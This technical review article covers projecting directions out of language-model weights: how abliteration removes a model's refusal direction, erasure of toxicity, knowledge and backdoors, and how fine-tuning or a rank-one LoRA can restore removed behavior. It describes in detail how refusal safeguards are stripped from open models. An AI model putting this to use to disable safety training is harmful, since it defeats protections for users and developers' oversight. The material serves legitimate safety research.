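# Can behavior projected out of a language model's weights be restored? Fine-tuning, activation and prompt attacks

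## What it means to project a direction out of a model's weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. Developers usually correct unwanted behavior in a trained model with more training. Weight projection instead changes the weights with a short calculation. Some behaviors accompany a recognizable pattern in the model's internal activity, and the calculation stops the model from producing that pattern. Researchers have used this edit to remove hidden triggers and, far more often, a chat model's habit of refusing harmful requests. How durable the change can be depends on what the calculation removes and what it leaves in the model.

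### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

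x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running vector is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the token's starting vector (its embedding) and everything the layers have added since. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The paper sets aside the normalization steps that rescale the vector along the way, because up to a scaling factor one can fold them into the neighboring matrices, but this simplification matters for the edit.

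Because the stream is a sum, we can measure how much of a given pattern it contains. A direction is a vector d of length one in the same space, and the dot product dᵀx measures how far the activation x extends along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in roughly this sense. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) start from this hypothesis in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* but note exceptions, such as the days of the week, which models represent as a circle.

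The common way to find a direction is to compare two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behavior (D⁺) and one that does not (D⁻). The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (mean of x over D⁺) − (mean of x over D⁻), and d = v / ‖v‖

This difference of means takes little compute, but it captures whatever separates the two sets. If the prompts in D⁺ are also longer, or mention chemistry more often, part of d will reflect length or chemistry. The vector may also overlap with the model's activations on ordinary text, so that removing it disturbs how the model processes that text too. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a study of backdoor removal, addresses this overlap by subtracting from v its component along the mean activation of ordinary samples before scaling the result to length one.

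A difference in averages shows only that the direction correlates with the behavior. The usual causal test is to add the direction to the activations to see whether the behavior appears, and to remove it to see whether the behavior stops. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) treat the first result as evidence that the direction is sufficient for the behavior and the second as evidence that it is necessary.

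### From activations to weights

Taking a direction away while the model runs is one form of activation steering. It means replacing each activation by

x′ = x − d(dᵀx)

The number dᵀx measures how much of d the activation contains. The formula subtracts that much of d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged.

The same operation fits into the weights. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream and z the vector it receives from inside its layer, so that the layer adds Wz. Projecting that contribution gives

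Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − d dᵀW) z

The bracket on the right does not depend on z, so one can compute it once, store it in place of W, and get the projected output for every possible input:

W′ = W − d dᵀW

This is write-side projection, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced as weight orthogonalization. The edited matrix W′ has no component along d, because dᵀd = 1 and so dᵀW′ = dᵀW − (dᵀd)dᵀW = 0.

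A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Take d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then

- dᵀW = 0.6·(1, 2) + 0.8·(3, 1) = (3, 2)
- d dᵀW has the rows 0.6·(3, 2) = (1.8, 1.2) and 0.8·(3, 2) = (2.4, 1.6)
- W′ has the rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6)
- dᵀW′ = 0.6·(−0.8, 0.8) + 0.8·(0.6, −0.6) = (0, 0)

For the input z = (1, 0), the original matrix outputs (1, 3) and the edited one outputs (−0.8, 0.6), which is (1, 3) minus its component along d. For z = (1, 1), the original output is (3, 4), which lies entirely along d, so the edited matrix outputs (0, 0).

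Editing one matrix removes d only from what that matrix adds to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues proved that the weight edit is equivalent to projecting d out of the whole stream at run time, but the proof assumes that the stream had no component along d before the matrix added to it. Any unedited component that writes to the stream would put d back, so the edit has to cover all of them: the token embeddings, the positional embeddings if the model has them, the output matrices of attention and of the MLPs, and any constant bias terms.

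Normalization can also break the equivalence. Some architectures normalize a layer's output after the matrix produces it and before it joins the stream, and this step multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Suppose the factors in the example are 1 and 2. The clean output (−0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.8, 1.2), whose component along d is 0.48 instead of zero. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that part of the direction still gets through in these models unless the editor accounts for the scaling.

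Projection need not be total. With a strength a between 0 and 1,

W′ = W − a d dᵀW

leaves a fraction 1 − a of the original component. With a = 0.5 the example gives the rows (0.1, 1.4) and (1.8, 0.2), and dᵀW′ falls from (3, 2) to (1.5, 1). Glass and colleagues also use the formula with the sign reversed, which strengthens a behavior that the model already has. Adding a fixed vector to the stream, the other common form of steering, does not fit into a matrix in this way because it does not depend on the input. It can only go into a bias term.

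One can also work from the other end and stop a matrix from responding to the direction in what it takes in. If W reads from the stream, then feeding it a projected activation gives W(x − d dᵀx), so the edited matrix is

W_read = W(I − d dᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This is read-side projection. The candidates for it are the query, key and value matrices, with which attention works out which tokens to draw on and what to take from them, and the input matrices of the MLPs; *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) sorts the matrices that read from the stream along these lines. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) carries out the same absorption of a correction into the following layer's weights, with an adjustable strength.

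If we treat the example matrix as a reader, projecting out d gives W_read, with rows (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.44, −1.08). This matrix sends d to zero, but its output can still have a component along d, since dᵀW_read = (0.96, −0.72). The two edits are therefore not interchangeable. Write-side projection removes the signal from the stream but leaves every reader as sensitive to it as before, which matters if someone later adds the signal back by hand. The two sides of one mechanism can also have different directions. For a feature inside an MLP, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a study of knowledge erasure, computes one vector from the input weights (what the MLP responds to) and another from the output weights (what it then adds), and the two need not coincide.

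For each matrix, the write-side edit destroys only the row vector dᵀW, which is (3, 2) in the example. Nobody can recover this vector from the edited matrix W′ alone, because W′ + d cᵀ projects to the same W′ for any row vector cᵀ. The edit is irreversible in that narrow sense. But in a model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, it removes one output dimension per matrix and leaves 4,095. The edit stops the layer from writing along d, but it doesn't delete the computation that led to that output. The vector z still carries whatever the layer computed before writing, apart from the indirect effects of edits further upstream.

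### The refusal direction and its revision

Most of what researchers know about weight projection comes from studying one behavior, refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Editing the weights to remove it lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average, though scores consistently fell further on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The technique became known as abliteration. Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, but left open whether it represented refusal, harm, danger, or something without a simple name.

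Later work has kept the practical result but found that more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of by averaging. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all non-negative combinations of some basis vectors, and the directions inside it also affect refusal, though less reliably as the dimension grows. They also found that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Removing one weakened another in later layers, because the nonlinear steps in between mix them. When they required that removing either direction leave the other unchanged at every layer, they still found several directions that influenced refusal.

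*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. It compared eleven sets of prompts, including hate speech, crime, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests for abilities the model lacks. The directions were clearly distinct, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any one of them raised refusals in much the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety prompts collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories.

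Wang and colleagues found a similar split in two models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. One direction was enough to control refusals that safety training had produced, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal in general, such as declining a physics question because the instructions say to decline everything.

These findings can be reconciled, because a behavior can occupy many dimensions and still have a single direction that turns it on or off. Young therefore warns against inferring that removal must be many-dimensional because the representation is. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why such a direction exists. It traces the direction, in a model of about one billion weights, to the training examples, in which nearly all refusals open with the same few words.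 Repetitive openings produce concentrated updates to the weights. This is a case study of one small model, so the explanation may not hold for larger ones.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removed a refusal direction from the activations of four models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Compliance with harmful requests rose, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in both reasoning and non-reasoning models from the Qwen family.

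Refusing a request also differs from representing it as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They showed that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training) can suppress refusal while the model still encodes the request as harmful. So projecting out the refusal direction, even successfully, may leave the model's representation of harmfulness in place. There is no obvious reason to expect a "toxicity direction" or a "backdoor direction" to capture everything its name suggests either.

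### One edit, two opposite uses

Weight projection can remove something harmful, such as toxic language, hazardous knowledge, or a backdoor (a hidden response that a secret trigger in the prompt sets off). In that case, a defender makes the edit and an attacker wants to undo it, so recovery is a safety failure. Projection can also remove refusal. The edit is then the attack, and recovery is a repair that the defender wants.

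The formula is the same in both cases, but results from one should be applied to the other with caution. Refusal resembles a choice between two replies, and a model that stops refusing still has all the abilities it needs to give the other reply. Knowledge of chemistry or the ability to write insults is probably not stored as that kind of switch. Russinovich (2026) surveyed the literature in *Fool's Gold* and reported finding no projection-style edit that removes a targeted generative capability without destroying the model. Backdoors look more promising because they have a trigger, but *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found that simply projecting out the backdoor direction also weakened refusal, since the two overlap.

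Few experiments have therefore tried to bring back harmful content after a strict projection. There is more evidence on the refusal direction and on unlearning, which means changing a trained model, usually by further training, so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Unlearned and projected models may fail in similar ways, but this hypothesis needs to be checked case by case.

### What an attacker can reach

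Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, sort attacks by what the attacker can change.

- **Prompts.** The attacker chooses the text that goes in and sees the text that comes out.
- **Activations.** The attacker can also add, remove or scale vectors inside the model while it runs.
- **Weights.** The attacker can alter the model itself, by training it further or by editing its matrices directly.

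People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface normally have only the first kind of access. Some companies also sell a restricted form of the third kind, fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the training data, and the company runs the training and keeps the weights. Testers who rely on prompts alone can't try every prompt, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the universe. The worst reply they find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst reply the model can give.

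Published or leaked weights give all three kinds of access at once. The recipient can run the model on their own hardware, inspect and change every intermediate value, and save an altered copy. They also control the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. Because they can delete it, it offers little protection in an open model. Arditi and colleagues found that, with refusal projected out, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model answered 22.6% of harmful test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

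Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no attacks on activations or weights. Broader test suites now exist, such as *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, including fine-tuning attacks on the weights and attacks on internal representations.

Fine-tuning, the most familiar way to change weights, means continuing to train a finished model on a new and usually much smaller set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data consist of example answers, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method can be used as an attack, with data chosen to restore what a defender removed, or for routine purposes,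 as when a company adapts a model to its customer service.

Full-parameter fine-tuning lets every weight in the model move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% as many. LoRA therefore needs far fewer resources, but it limits the kinds of change that training can make. Glass and colleagues chose full-parameter training for their study of edited models because they considered it the worst case for an edit's survival.

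LoRA's rank limit does not, however, prevent it from undoing a write-side projection. The difference between the original and edited matrices is W − W′ = d(dᵀW), a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Even a rank-one LoRA update is therefore large enough to restore everything the projection removed from a matrix. Projection sets the component along d to zero once and does not constrain how later training changes the weights.

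## Methods that edit harmful content out of the weights

An attack can restore only what an edit removed, so evaluating attacks requires first knowing how much these edits remove and what else they damage. The main difficulty in editing is finding directions that represent the harmful content and little else, since the projection itself is easy to compute. This difficulty varies with the content, and researchers have developed different procedures for toxic language, knowledge of a subject, and backdoors.

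### Toxic language

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which projects out several directions at once. The method requires pairs of sentences, each made up of an ordinary sentence and a toxic variant of it. At each layer, it records one vector per sentence and stacks the vectors as the rows of two matrices, X⁺ for the toxic sentences and X⁻ for the ordinary ones. It then takes four steps.

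1. Subtract the matrices: T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻. What the two sentences of a pair have in common, such as their topic, should largely cancel.
2. Remove the common mean. With μ as the average row of X⁻, compute T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²), so that no row keeps a component along μ.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to T. This yields perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences they account for. Keep the top k, v₁ to v_k.
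4. Replace each chosen matrix W with W′ = (I − P)W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.

The last step of ProFS is write-side projection with k directions instead of one. It changes only the output matrices of the MLPs in the upper layers. In GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million weights, these are layers 15 to 24 of 24. The attention matrices, the embeddings and the lower layers are unchanged, so they can still write along the toxic directions.

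Step 2 matters more than it may seem. When Uppaal and colleagues looked up which words the vectors of one GPT-2 layer most resemble, μ matched commas and words like "the". The top two singular vectors matched swear words, and the next two matched general topics such as politics. Without step 2, the edit cut the model's toxicity score from 48.0% to 9.9%, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. (The toxicity score is a classifier's average rating of the model's continuations of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.)

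With step 2 included, using 500 sentence pairs lowered toxicity to 26.8% and raised perplexity to 32.5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the ordinary sentence of each pair, lowered toxicity only to 37.6% with the same number of pairs, but it left perplexity almost unchanged. The editing method is sensitive to the choice of layers, and editing layers 1 to 10 instead raised toxicity to 74.6%.

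Results on larger models are more modest. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested the edited models that the ProFS team had released. The edit lowered toxicity from 50.4% to 34.8% in Mistral 7B and from 50.9% to 42.3% in GPT-J (6 billion weights). Perplexity rose from 7.7 to 8.9 in Mistral and from 13.4 to 16.0 in GPT-J. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The edit therefore largely preserved general ability, but it left most of the toxicity in these two models. When Singh and colleagues added a projection at the final layer while the model ran, using directions found by a different method, toxicity fell further, to 29.7% in Mistral and 34.0% in GPT-J, so some of the toxic signal had evidently still been reaching the end of the residual stream.

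ProFS also seems to change a model's writing tendencies more than its knowledge. After the edit, Mistral could still explain the history of a swear word when asked.

The word "robust" in the title of the ProFS paper refers to labeling errors in the data, not to an attacker who changes the weights afterwards. If an annotator swaps the toxic and the ordinary sentence of a pair, the corresponding row t of the difference matrix T becomes −t. The singular vectors depend only on TᵀT, which is a sum of terms ttᵀ, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ equals ttᵀ. So the swap changes nothing as long as μ stays about the same, which it does because toxic and ordinary sentences have nearly identical averages. With half the labels wrong, ProFS still reached 28.2% toxicity, while DPO ended at 51.4%, worse than the original model.

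### Knowledge of a subject

Toxic text differs from ordinary text in its vocabulary, so comparing pairs of toxic and ordinary sentences can isolate the difference. A model's knowledge of Harry Potter or uranium has no ordinary counterpart to compare against, so methods for erasing it search the weights for the subject.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, started from the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum,

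MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_nv_n

where aᵢ is how strongly neuron i fires on the input and vᵢ is the fixed vector that this neuron adds to the stream. A single vᵢ often mixes several concepts, so deleting whole vectors would damage unrelated knowledge. Their method, PISCES, first breaks the vectors down with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express activations as sums of a few features drawn from a very large dictionary. The edit then goes as follows.

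1. Express every vᵢ as a list of amounts, one for each feature in the dictionary.
2. Find the features that promote words belonging to the subject. A program makes the selection and a person checks it.
3. Pick out the vectors in which one of these features is strong, relative to the largest amount m̂ of that feature in any vector.
4. In those vectors, replace the amount of the feature with −s·m̂, where s sets the strength of the edit.
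5. Convert the altered list back into a vector and store it in place of vᵢ.

PISCES makes the unwanted component negative, whereas projection would set it to zero, so a neuron that used to promote "Hogwarts" now suppresses it. The method does not change attention, the embeddings or the MLPs' input matrices. It also leaves most of the vectors unchanged, because the conversion in step 5 is slightly inexact and the errors would add up if more were edited.

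Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven subjects with open-ended questions. Gemma 2 2B kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on the erased subject, 84.1% on neighboring subjects (such as other fantasy series when Harry Potter was erased) and 97.2% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 7.7%, 87.6% and 99.4%. Of the four other methods compared, RMU did the least damage to other knowledge. It trains the model to send its activations on the forget set (the text to be unlearned) toward a random vector. On Gemma, RMU removed less of the target knowledge than PISCES and did more damage, leaving 21.8% of the original accuracy on the erased subject and 77.2% on neighboring subjects. On Llama, RMU's figures were 8.3%, 86.7% and 99.3%. These differ from the PISCES results by well within the margins of error, so before any attack PISCES has a clear lead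 only on Gemma.

Its success also depends on whether the autoencoder has a clean feature for the subject. The better the selected features matched the subject, the less accuracy remained (a correlation of −0.72 across the eleven subjects). The method worked well for baseball and golf but badly for uranium, and hazardous technical knowledge is what a defender would most want to remove. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, measured this selectivity directly by deleting the features most responsible for one category of text and checking whether detectors for the other categories still worked. Some autoencoder designs did clearly better than others, so the editor doesn't fully control the quality of such an edit.

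Open-ended questions can also make a method look more effective than it is, since a model that no longer produces an answer may still recognize it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* leaves PISCES out of its main comparison because PISCES suppresses free-form answers but erases knowledge poorly when tested with multiple-choice questions. The study tunes its own methods on multiple choice, where a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the rate for guessing.

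Its first method, EMBER, edits the token embeddings, which MLP edits never touch. It takes the tokens from 300 Wikipedia sentences about the subject and 300 neutral ones, and approximates their embeddings by sums of shared directions:

e_t ≈ Y₁ₜz₁ + Y₂ₜz₂ + … + Y_kₜz_k

Here z₁ to z_k are the directions, and Yᵢₜ is the amount of zᵢ in token t. Each direction may appear in only 1% of the tokens, which favors directions that a few related words share. EMBER keeps those that occur mainly in the subject's own tokens, and a language model checks that the tokens really fit. On average only two or three directions survive per subject. The edit then subtracts their contribution from the subject's tokens:

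e_t′ = e_t − a · (sum of Yᵢₜzᵢ over the selected directions)

With a = 1, this removes exactly what the factorization attributed to the subject, though larger values often worked better. The amount subtracted comes from the factorization rather than the dot product with zᵢ, so some component along zᵢ can remain, and the edit is not quite a projection. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary and nothing else in the model.

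The second method, SNMF, edits the MLPs and comes closest to strict projection of a concept. It is named after the semi-nonnegative matrix factorization it uses to split each layer's neuron activations into features. Each feature involves 1% of the layer's neurons. Multiplying a feature by the MLP's weights gives the two directions described earlier, one that activates the feature and one that the feature writes. SNMF applies read-side projection along the first and write-side projection along the second.

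Even so, it differs from strict projection in two ways. First, it edits only the neurons most involved in the subject, fewer than 3% of them in Gemma and 5% in Llama, so the others can still write along the same direction. Second, the strength a can exceed 1. The edit leaves a fraction 1 − a of the original component, so a strength of 4 triples the component's size and reverses its sign. The search for the best setting covered strengths of 1, 4, 7 and 10, and only a strength of 1 gives a strict projection.

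The table shows percent accuracy averaged over 18 subjects, with Gemma 2 2B before the slash and Llama 3.1 8B after it. The questions on the erased and neighboring subjects are multiple-choice.

| Edit | Erased subject | Neighboring subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 / 84.4 | 89.2 / 92.4 | 54.2 / 65.0 |
| EMBER | 49.4 / 45.8 | 86.4 / 85.4 | 53.7 / 63.6 |
| SNMF | 43.7 / 43.8 | 69.9 / 75.1 | 48.4 / 58.7 |
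| SNMF and EMBER | 37.7 / 29.1 | 77.8 / 76.4 | 51.0 / 60.4 |
| RMU | 43.4 / 22.8 | 72.4 / 78.0 | 50.3 / 62.2 |
| RMU and EMBER | 29.9 / 22.2 | 80.8 / 81.6 | 51.8 / 62.0 |

EMBER alone removes a good part of the knowledge with little loss elsewhere. Random noise on the same Llama embeddings left accuracy on the erased subject at 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters. SNMF alone removes somewhat more, but it lowers accuracy by 17 to 19 points on neighboring subjects and by about 6 on MMLU. Combining the two brings Llama close to guessing on the erased subject, but accuracy on neighboring subjects still falls by 16 points. When Llama had to answer in its own words, accuracy on neighboring subjects fell further, from 79.3% to 56.1%.

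RMU, which relies on training, does at least as well as SNMF on Llama, so editing by projection has no general advantage before an attack. But relearning attacks restored less of the knowledge after PISCES and SNMF than after RMU. These results concern facts about a subject, so they don't contradict Russinovich's negative finding on generative capabilities.

The damage tends to affect words associated mostly with the erased subject. After SNMF and EMBER removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose normally. But when asked to define romance, it described a style of music, and when asked for a romantic movie, it repeated itself in a loop. Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry after Harry Potter was removed.

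### Backdoors in image classifiers

A backdoor is a much narrower target. To plant one in an image classifier, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, to some of the training images and labels those images as one class. The trained classifier then outputs that class whenever the trigger appears.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, applied the refusal-direction method to this problem. A vision transformer treats small patches of an image as tokens and otherwise works much like a language model. The researchers took clean images, made copies with the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations within each pair. To test whether the resulting direction was causal, they added it to the activations of clean images, and the model assigned 93.7% of the images to the attacker's class. They then projected the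 direction out of the initial embedding layer and every attention and MLP output matrix, which covers far more of the components that write to the residual stream than ProFS or SNMF does.

In 33 models with a working backdoor, the edit cut the average share of triggered images assigned to the attacker's class from 97.7% to 6.7%. Accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0% on clean images and rose from 2.1% to 64.7% on triggered ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to the trigger distorting the image. The edit failed only against an attack that blends a pattern into CIFAR-100 images, and the success rate of every other attack fell below 5%.

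These are the cleanest results for any edit in this section, but they depend on knowing the trigger and having pairs of images that differ only in that trigger. A defender who finds a suspicious model online normally has no such pairs, and Karayalçin and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a defense. Language models may also be harder to edit this way, because *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found an overlap with refusal in them.

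### What exact linear erasure guarantees

All the results so far are measurements on particular test sets. Concept erasure, an older line of work that aims to remove attributes such as gender from a model's representations, offers a stronger guarantee. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for erasing a concept and proves that linear classifiers cannot detect the concept afterward.

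It ensures a property called linear guardedness. A linear classifier bases its prediction on a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. A representation is linearly guarded if no such classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than one that always gives the same answer. This holds exactly when the activations and the concept have zero covariance. For a yes-or-no concept, that means the average activation is the same whether the concept is present or absent.

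Let v be the difference between those two averages, μ now the mean of all activations, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. If Σ is invertible, LEACE replaces each activation x with

r(x) = x − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

Before the edit, the two averages differ by v. The formula subtracts v · (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) = v from that difference, so the averages coincide afterward. Ordinary projection along d = v/‖v‖ also makes them coincide, because v − d(dᵀv) = 0, so it makes the activations linearly guarded too. LEACE differs in making the smallest possible change, measured by the average squared distance between old and new activations.

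The guarantee thus covers the simple difference-of-means projection, at the layer and for the kind of text used to compute the averages, though even there it leaves many questions unanswered. It does not cover ProFS, PISCES, EMBER or SNMF, because none of them is designed to make the averages equal.

Nonlinear recovery is the most obvious gap. Suppose that along some direction half of all toxic texts have the value −1, the other half +1, and all ordinary texts 0. Both averages are 0, so the representation is already linearly guarded and LEACE would remove nothing. Yet squaring the value separates toxic from ordinary texts perfectly. The MLPs in later layers are nonlinear, so the model could use such a pattern. Even a simple cutoff at 0.5 would classify three quarters of an even mix correctly, because the guarantee concerns average loss, not the accuracy of every cutoff. RLACE, a related method,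 pits a predictor trained to recover the concept against a projection trained to prevent it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes this predictor as linear too.

A linear classifier can also detect a concept within part of a dataset even when it can't detect it across the whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes guardedness across a whole dataset from guardedness within each category of the task. If toxicity raises some coordinate in news articles and lowers it equally in forum posts, toxic and non-toxic texts can have the same overall average, but a linear classifier given only news articles will still detect toxicity.

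The guarantee does not cover retraining, because the theorem describes one fixed distribution of activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those activations, so the two averages may differ again, and the proof does not show that this would take much time or compute. The theorem also covers only whether a label can be read from an activation, not what the model can write. Hiding from the activations that a text is about chemistry would not by itself remove the model's knowledge of chemistry.

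### Whether safety has directions of its own

Everything above assumes that the unwanted content has directions of its own, which may be false for harmful behavior in general. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on math problems, on harmful instructions, or on a mixture that was 20% harmful, and compared the resulting weight changes with that subspace.

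Harmful training and math training produced weight updates with equal shares of their size inside the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have had a larger share there. Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, for both math skill and harmfulness. Any change to the weights along these directions seems to have a large effect.

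The experiment with mixed data most directly tests whether a projection can remove harmful behavior and keep math skill. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the mixture raised math accuracy from 47% to about 60% and raised a harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of the candidate directions from the update, math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing these directions hurt math accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. When they repeated the test layer by layer, they found no layer where one fell without the other.

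They also compared the updates with each other, without assuming any particular subspace. The harmful update overlapped most with the math update and less with the safety-training update. In the activations, too, two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with harmless prompts.

This is good evidence against a broad "harmfulness subspace" that a defender could project out without losing general ability, but weaker evidence against narrower edits. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the changes made by fine-tuning rather than deleting content from a finished model, and their overlap measure compares the directions in which weights or activations vary most. A direction can account for little of that variation and still control a behavior. Refusal seems to be such a case, since Arditi and colleagues removed it with little loss of general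 ability. But refusal is a single kind of response, and a backdoor is a single association between a trigger and a class. Harmfulness covers many things a model can do, most of which use the same abilities as harmless work, so a projection wide enough to remove them all would probably also remove much of that ability.

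## How ordinary fine-tuning brings a removed behavior back

People who download an open model often train it further on their own data, usually without thinking about any edit an earlier developer made to its weights. An edit has to survive this training to be of lasting use. Glass and colleagues tested this on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from which they had projected out the refusal direction. After one kind of routine training, all five models refused far more often, even though the edit was still almost entirely in place.

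### Refusal after routine training

Glass and colleagues projected the direction out completely at every layer of three Llama models. For Qwen3 14B and SOLAR 10.7B, they used partial projection, with a separate strength for each layer. They then trained all the weights of each edited model in two ways.

The supervised training used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of the answers, or some 260, are refusals. The reinforcement learning used prompts from a public set of conversations, some of them harmful. A second model scored the replies and gave harmful ones lower scores, but the model being trained never received a written refusal to imitate. The researchers included this slight pressure toward refusal deliberately, because training unrelated to refusal would barely test the edit.

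The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, as judged by another language model. The last column is a control, showing results for unedited models after the same supervised training.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised training | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Unedited, then supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
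| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

On average the edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised training and 2% under reinforcement learning. The edit still lowered SOLAR's refusal rate by 17 points after training, to 62%, compared with 79% for an unedited control given the same training. The edited model's rate was nevertheless slightly above its original 60%, because the training also raised refusals in the unedited model.

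The models differed widely in how much of the edit's effect they lost, with Llama 3 8B losing 44% and Qwen3 losing 85%. Each refusal rate was measured on only 100 requests, so rates in the middle of the range are uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is too little to explain that difference. The two models with partial edits recovered the most, but they also come from different families than the rest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the edit type from that of the model family.

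For comparison, Glass and colleagues strengthened a direction for brevity in the same five models. Answers to requests for a brief summary shrank from an average of 108 tokens to 61. They averaged 69 tokens after supervised training and 59 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the short answers, because unedited models still averaged 96 tokens after it. The researchers conclude that an edit fades to the extent that training works against it, and that OpenOrca contains refusals but few examples that specifically reward long answers.

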